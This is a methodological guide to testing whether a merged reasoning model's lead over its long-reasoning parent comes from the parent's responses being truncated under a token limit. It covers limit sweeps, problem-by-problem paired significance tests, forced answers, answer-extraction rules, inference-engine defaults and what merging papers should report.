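When a merged model beats its long-reasoning parent under a token limit, a tester can estimate how much of the lead comes from finishing earlier. The five steps below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

### Step 1: Count the truncated responses

The tester first reports the truncation rate and response lengths of both models. Verma recommends reporting every accuracy score with the token limit, the median and some high percentiles of response length, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the conditions that make the software stop. All of these come from records that a test produces anyway.

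If the limit cut off 0.5% of the parent's responses, truncation can explain at most half a percentage point of the merge's lead, and the remaining steps matter much less. If it cut off a large share, the tester needs those steps to find out how much of the lead comes from truncation.

Each benchmark needs its own truncation rate. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured truncation for Qwen3.5-4B at several token limits. A 32K-token limit cut off 0.5% of responses on GPQA-Diamond, 33% on AIME problems and 52% on LiveCodeBench coding problems.

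The tester should count loops separately, since more tokens won't fix them. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) gives a rule for detecting loops in saved text. The software takes the last 64 characters of the reasoning, finds their nearest earlier occurrence, and treats the distance between the two as one cycle. It then follows the repetition backwards and reports a loop if the repeated text covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. The rule misses models that repeat the same reasoning in different words.

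Twist and colleagues applied it to seven small reasoning models on coding tests, with greedy decoding and a 32K-token limit. Of the responses that reached the limit while still reasoning, 94% contained a loop. The share was 62% for one model, OLMo3-7B, so a tester can't assume that every response that reaches the limit contains a loop.

### Step 2: Sweep the limit for both models

Next, the tester raises the token limit and rescores both models until each score levels off and few responses are cut off. If the merged model's lead shrinks or reverses, truncation caused at least part of the original lead.

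If the prompt doesn't mention the token limit, a sweep needs only one run, at the highest limit. The tester can then cut the saved responses at any lower limit and mark them again. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* replayed about 15,000 saved responses this way. Reusing the same responses also keeps random variation between runs out of the comparison.

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with an 8K-token limit. They found a reversal when they compared the trained model with the original on 60 AIME problems, using 16 responses per problem.

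| Token limit | Original model | Trained model | Trained model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 0.0% | 1.1% | +1.1 points |
| 4K | 0.3% | 22.7% | +22.4 |
| 8K | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41.2 |
| 16K | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22.3 |
| 32K | 65.4% | 56.5% | −8.9 |
| 64K | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22.3 |

Testing only up to 16K tokens would show a gain of 22 points, but at 64K the trained model scores 22 points lower than the original. The original's score was still rising at 64K, so the true gap may be slightly larger. Merging doesn't train a model under a token limit, so merged models won't necessarily lose this much.

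DeepSeek-R1-7B, the parent in many merging papers, has already been tested at two token limits. Wu and colleagues measured 51.0% on OlympiadBench and 87.4% on MATH500 with a limit of about 10,000 tokens. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 67.3% and 94.1% with a limit of 32,768. Decoding and software also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole rise. Wu and colleagues' merges have no matching scores at the higher limit, so only the parent can be compared.

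The following example is invented. A parent and a merge each attempt 12 problems under a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Problem | Parent's tokens | Parent's answer | Merge's tokens | Merge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | Correct | 900 | Correct |
| 2 | 3,000 | Correct | 1,200 | Correct |
| 3 | 5,200 | Correct | 1,800 | Correct |
| 4 | 7,700 | Correct | 2,900 | Wrong |
| 5 | 6,500 | Wrong | 2,400 | Correct |
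| 6 | 12,400 | Correct | 3,900 | Correct |
| 7 | 14,800 | Correct | 4,600 | Correct |
| 8 | 19,500 | Correct | 6,200 | Correct |
| 9 | 17,000 | Correct | 5,500 | Wrong |
| 10 | 13,000 | Wrong | 4,800 | Correct |
| 11 | 32,000 (loop) | None | 3,300 | Correct |
| 12 | 21,000 | Wrong | 7,000 | Wrong |

The merge solves nine problems with a limit of 10,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The parent solves four at 10,000, six at 16,000 and eight at 32,000. The merge's lead falls from five problems to one, so truncation accounts for four of the five problems in its lead at 10,000 tokens.

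### Step 3: Compare the models problem by problem

Testing both models at several token limits shows how much of the merge's lead over its parent disappears as the limit rises, and comparing their results on individual problems helps explain why. Under the 10,000-token limit in the example, the merge solves six problems that the parent doesn't.

| What happened to the parent | Problems | Does the merge's win survive a higher limit? |
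|---|---|---|
| Finished with a wrong answer | 5 | Yes |
| Cut off, but correct with more tokens | 6, 7, 8 | No |
| Cut off, and wrong with more tokens | 10 | Yes |
| Looped | 11 | Yes, but perhaps not at other sampling settings |

The tester should rerun looped problems at the settings the parent's developer recommends. If the parent then solves problem 11, the merge's lead at 32,000 tokens disappears.

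Sorting only the wins would miss problem 9, which neither model solves at 10,000 tokens but the parent solves with a higher limit. This is why the merge's lead falls by four problems even though only three of its wins disappear.

Some improvements come almost entirely from finishing more often. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, compressed a small Qwen model by storing most of its weights in about two bits each, and tested each stage of their method on the same MATH500 problems. One stage, which chose the rounded weights more carefully, raised accuracy among finished responses by 10.4 points but barely changed how many finished. Another stage, which adjusted the scale factors that multiply those weights, raised the share of responses that finished by 12.3 points, with no clear change in accuracy among them. An overall score would have shown both stages as improvements without showing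 this difference.

### How little 30 problems can settle

The same problem-by-problem marks allow a better significance test than comparing two percentages. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the models disagree. Let b be the number that only the parent solved and c the larger number that only the merge solved. The chance of a split at least this uneven between two equally accurate models is

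p = 2 × P(X ≥ c), where X follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½

The factor of 2 allows for a lead in either direction. Kübler and colleagues leave it out because they look only for losses.

In the invented example at 10,000 tokens, c is 6 and b is 1, so p = 2 × 8 ÷ 128 = 12.5%. Even a score of nine to four is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level.

AIME24 has 30 problems. If a merge solves every problem its parent solves, it must solve six more to reach that level, a lead of 20 points. If the merge misses two problems that the parent solves, it must solve ten that the parent misses, which raises the required lead to 27 points. The early merging papers reported AIME24 gains of 13 points or less.

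Larger tests help a great deal. If two equally accurate models disagree on a share d of n problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(d ÷ n)

If exactly one of two compared runs is correct on 20% of problems, the standard error of their accuracy difference is 8.2 points on 30 problems and 2.0 points on MATH500's 500 problems. Detecting a true 2-point gain four times out of five requires about 3,900 problems.

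Repeated runs are also necessary, because a model that samples its tokens can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, with the largest variation on small tests, and recommends at least ten runs on AIME24. But ten runs cover the same 30 problems, so a tester can't treat the results as coming from 300 independent problems. Sukthanker and Cameron instead average each problem's results, then test whether the differences between two models could arise if the sign of each problem's difference were random.

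Truncation can still cause a statistically significant gain, because significance tests only rule out chance. Under a tight enough token limit, a merge could beat its parent with very high significance and still plateau at a lower accuracy as the limit rises.

### Step 4: Repeat the selection at a higher limit

If the researcher chose the merge from many candidates, the tester should repeat the selection at a token limit high enough that few of the candidates' answers are cut off. If the best-scoring merge now has a smaller merge weight, the original limit probably favoured a merge that gives shorter answers.

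Finding different winners after one search at each limit is weak evidence of fitting the limit, because the winner on a small fitness test depends partly on luck. The tester needs to run several searches at each limit, with different random seeds, to see whether the winning merge weights shift consistently. If the same merge wins at both limits, the limit probably didn't distort the choice, but the merge's lead over the parent could still come from truncation.

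In Sukthanker and Cameron's results, two compressed versions of a model swapped rank when the token limit changed. When they stopped the reasoning after 4K tokens and asked for an answer, the first version scored 45.8% on MATH500 and the second 43.4%. After 16K tokens, the first scored 37.2% and the second 41.0%. Each comparison used a single response per problem, so either gap could be due to chance, but a researcher choosing by these scores would have kept a different version at each limit.

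### Step 5: Test on other tasks

A gain caused by the parent's truncation should nearly vanish on tasks that the parent finishes well within the token limit, while a gain in problem-solving may remain. The new tasks should therefore vary in length and difficulty, and the tester shouldn't have used any of them to choose the merge. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that two trained models improved somewhat on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025, which suggests that their developers had fitted the older test.

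Testing on only one new task could mislead. At a 64K limit, models that Zavidnyi and colleagues had trained on mathematics with an 8K limit trailed the original model by more than 20 points on AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap was only 2.2 points, and responses were less than half as long. Someone who tested only on GPQA-Diamond would conclude that the training had shortened responses with almost no loss of accuracy.

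The gap on LiveCodeBench was even smaller, at 1.0 point, but the 64K limit still cut off 45% of the original model's responses. The original model might gain more with a higher limit, unless most of those responses were stuck in loops.

Harder tasks usually need longer responses, so this step can't fully separate the effects of length and difficulty. A merged model that does badly on hard problems may be unable to solve them, or it may stop too early.

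### Does forcing an answer solve the problem?

A tester can force an answer when the reasoning reaches the token limit, instead of raising the limit. This can show whether a model's lead comes from finishing more often. One of Sukthanker and Cameron's compressed models scored 39.0% on MATH500 under ordinary marking, while a larger compressed file of the same model scored 27.8%. When they forced answers after 1K to 16K tokens of reasoning, the two were within about 2 points of each other at every setting, so the 11-point lead came from finishing more responses.

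Forced answers recover only some of the correct answers that a limit removes. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' tests, forcing answers at 4K tokens raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on LiveCodeBench and 56.2 on GPQA-Diamond. On AIME, it gained almost 80 points when it had 64K tokens to finish on its own. A merge may therefore score higher than a parent's forced answers and still plateau at a lower accuracy than that parent.

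The large rise on GPQA-Diamond partly reflects its multiple-choice format, where a guess can be right. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, models forced to answer without reasoning averaged 53.4% on five multiple-choice tests, compared with 76.9% for full responses. The result also depends on which model answers. Reasoning models forced to answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning averaged 71.7%, but the average was 75.8% when their unfinished reasoning was given to Jev, a model that picks an option without writing text. A forced-answer score therefore measures the answering model's knowledge and guessing as well as the reasoning.

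Forcing a model to answer can also give it extra tokens. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared an ordinary limit of 512 tokens with a version that ended the reasoning at 512 tokens and allowed 1,500 more for the answer. The second version left far fewer responses unfinished, but it changed both the stopping rule and the total number of tokens allowed. A fair comparison gives both methods the same total.

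Even so, forced answers make a useful baseline for practical claims. Twist and colleagues raised one model's average coding accuracy by almost 20 points just by ending its reasoning after a moderate number of tokens. If a user can get the same benefit as merging by forcing the parent model to answer, there is less reason to merge.

### Other causes that look like truncation

A merged model can inherit a clearer answer format from its short-answer parent, so some marking programs will find more of its answers. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K and marked it with three extraction rules.

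| Extraction rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 90.37% |
| Number after a set marker | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "the answer is", or a final equals sign | 54.59% |

The loosest rule sometimes took a number from the middle of the working as the answer. The score moved by 36 points even though no model changed. The tester can check for this by marking the saved responses with a second program and reading a sample of the merged model's wins by hand. Testing at several token limits won't reveal it, because a formatting advantage can remain at every limit.

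The *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, can matter almost as much. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five engines and a reference program with the same weights, prompts and greedy decoding. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 78.5% on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine, a difference of 16.6 points.

Most of that gap came from two default settings. Ollama penalised repeated tokens, and turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. It also added an extra token at the start of the prompt, and removing that raised the score by 7.4 points. (Pape and colleagues tested the two changes separately, so the gains don't add up to the gap.)

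Running the parent and the merge on one engine doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a default setting can hurt one model and barely affect another. Qwen3-4B's GSM8K scores differed by less than half a point across the same engines. A repetition penalty might hurt a model more if it writes long reasoning and keeps returning to the same quantities.

A higher token limit can't explain all differences between published scores either. Wu and colleagues measured 89.3% on GSM8K for DeepSeek-R1-7B with a limit of about 10,000 tokens. Pape and colleagues allowed the model 32,768 tokens, but their best score was about 11 points lower.

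Prompt format complicates testing merges because the two parents may work best with different formats. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that models generally did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format, and that scores fell without that format. A merge tested in its better format could beat a parent tested in a worse one. Solved examples in the prompt can also change scores. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, its score on a general knowledge test ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

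Greedy decoding makes loops more likely, but sampling doesn't always prevent long responses. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* found substantial truncation in two models at their recommended sampling settings.

Greedy decoding does not always reproduce the same text either. When Verma changed only the software that computes attention, a core operation in these models, 55% of Qwen3-8B's responses to 256 GSM8K problems changed, and accuracy moved from 90.2% to 92.6%. Repeating the test with unchanged software altered fewer than 1% of responses. A problem-by-problem comparison between two set-ups may therefore show wins and losses that have nothing to do with merging.

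### What a merging paper should report

At a minimum, a paper that claims an accuracy gain from merging should give the following for the merge and its long-reasoning parent:

- the token limit, truncation rate, loop rate, and median and 95th-percentile lengths on each benchmark
- accuracy at the original limit and at one high enough that very few responses are cut off, apart from loops
- the mark, length and stopping reason for every response, so that others can run the paired test
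- the prompt, sampling settings, answer extractor, and inference engine with its version
- the number of candidates tried and the token limit used to choose among them

Most of this is easy to record, but researchers often leave it out. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 conference papers that ran language models locally and released no code. Only 36% of them named the engine.

### Checking hundreds of candidates

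Running the models at the higher limit takes the most compute. Raising the limit adds little compute when nearly every response already finishes, as in Verma's GSM8K sweep, but long-reasoning models can use many of the extra tokens on hard problems. Qwen3.5-4B averaged more than 27,000 tokens per AIME response at the highest limit Zavidnyi and colleagues used.

Suppose a search tests 200 candidates on 50 problems each, with an average of 3,000 tokens per response, for a total of 30 million tokens. If 15% of responses hit the limit and each needs 8,000 more tokens on average, letting them all continue adds 12 million tokens, or 40%. Continuing only the responses from ten finalists and the parent adds about 660,000 tokens, or 2%.

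The method that needs less compute can miss a good merge that the search discarded early because its responses were too long. The finalists should therefore include some candidates with smaller merge weights than the winner, even if they scored lower. Sukthanker and Cameron's method for choosing between two finalists would also suit merges. They collected four responses to each of 313 new problems and kept the more accurate model if the difference was significant in the paired test. Otherwise, they kept the smaller model. For merges, a researcher could instead keep the model with shorter responses when the difference is not significant.

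Stopping loops early would save more tokens, since a response that stays in a loop will reach any limit. But Twist and colleagues' rule checks only whether a response is looping at its end, so their results don't show how often models escape a loop partway through. A search that stopped every response at the first sign of repetition might discard some correct answers.

Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to reduce computation, which is to drop problems on which the models are unlikely to disagree. They cut one large benchmark almost in half this way and kept most of the informative problems. For merges, researchers should use runs at the higher limit to choose which problems to keep, so that few of the disagreements come from truncation.
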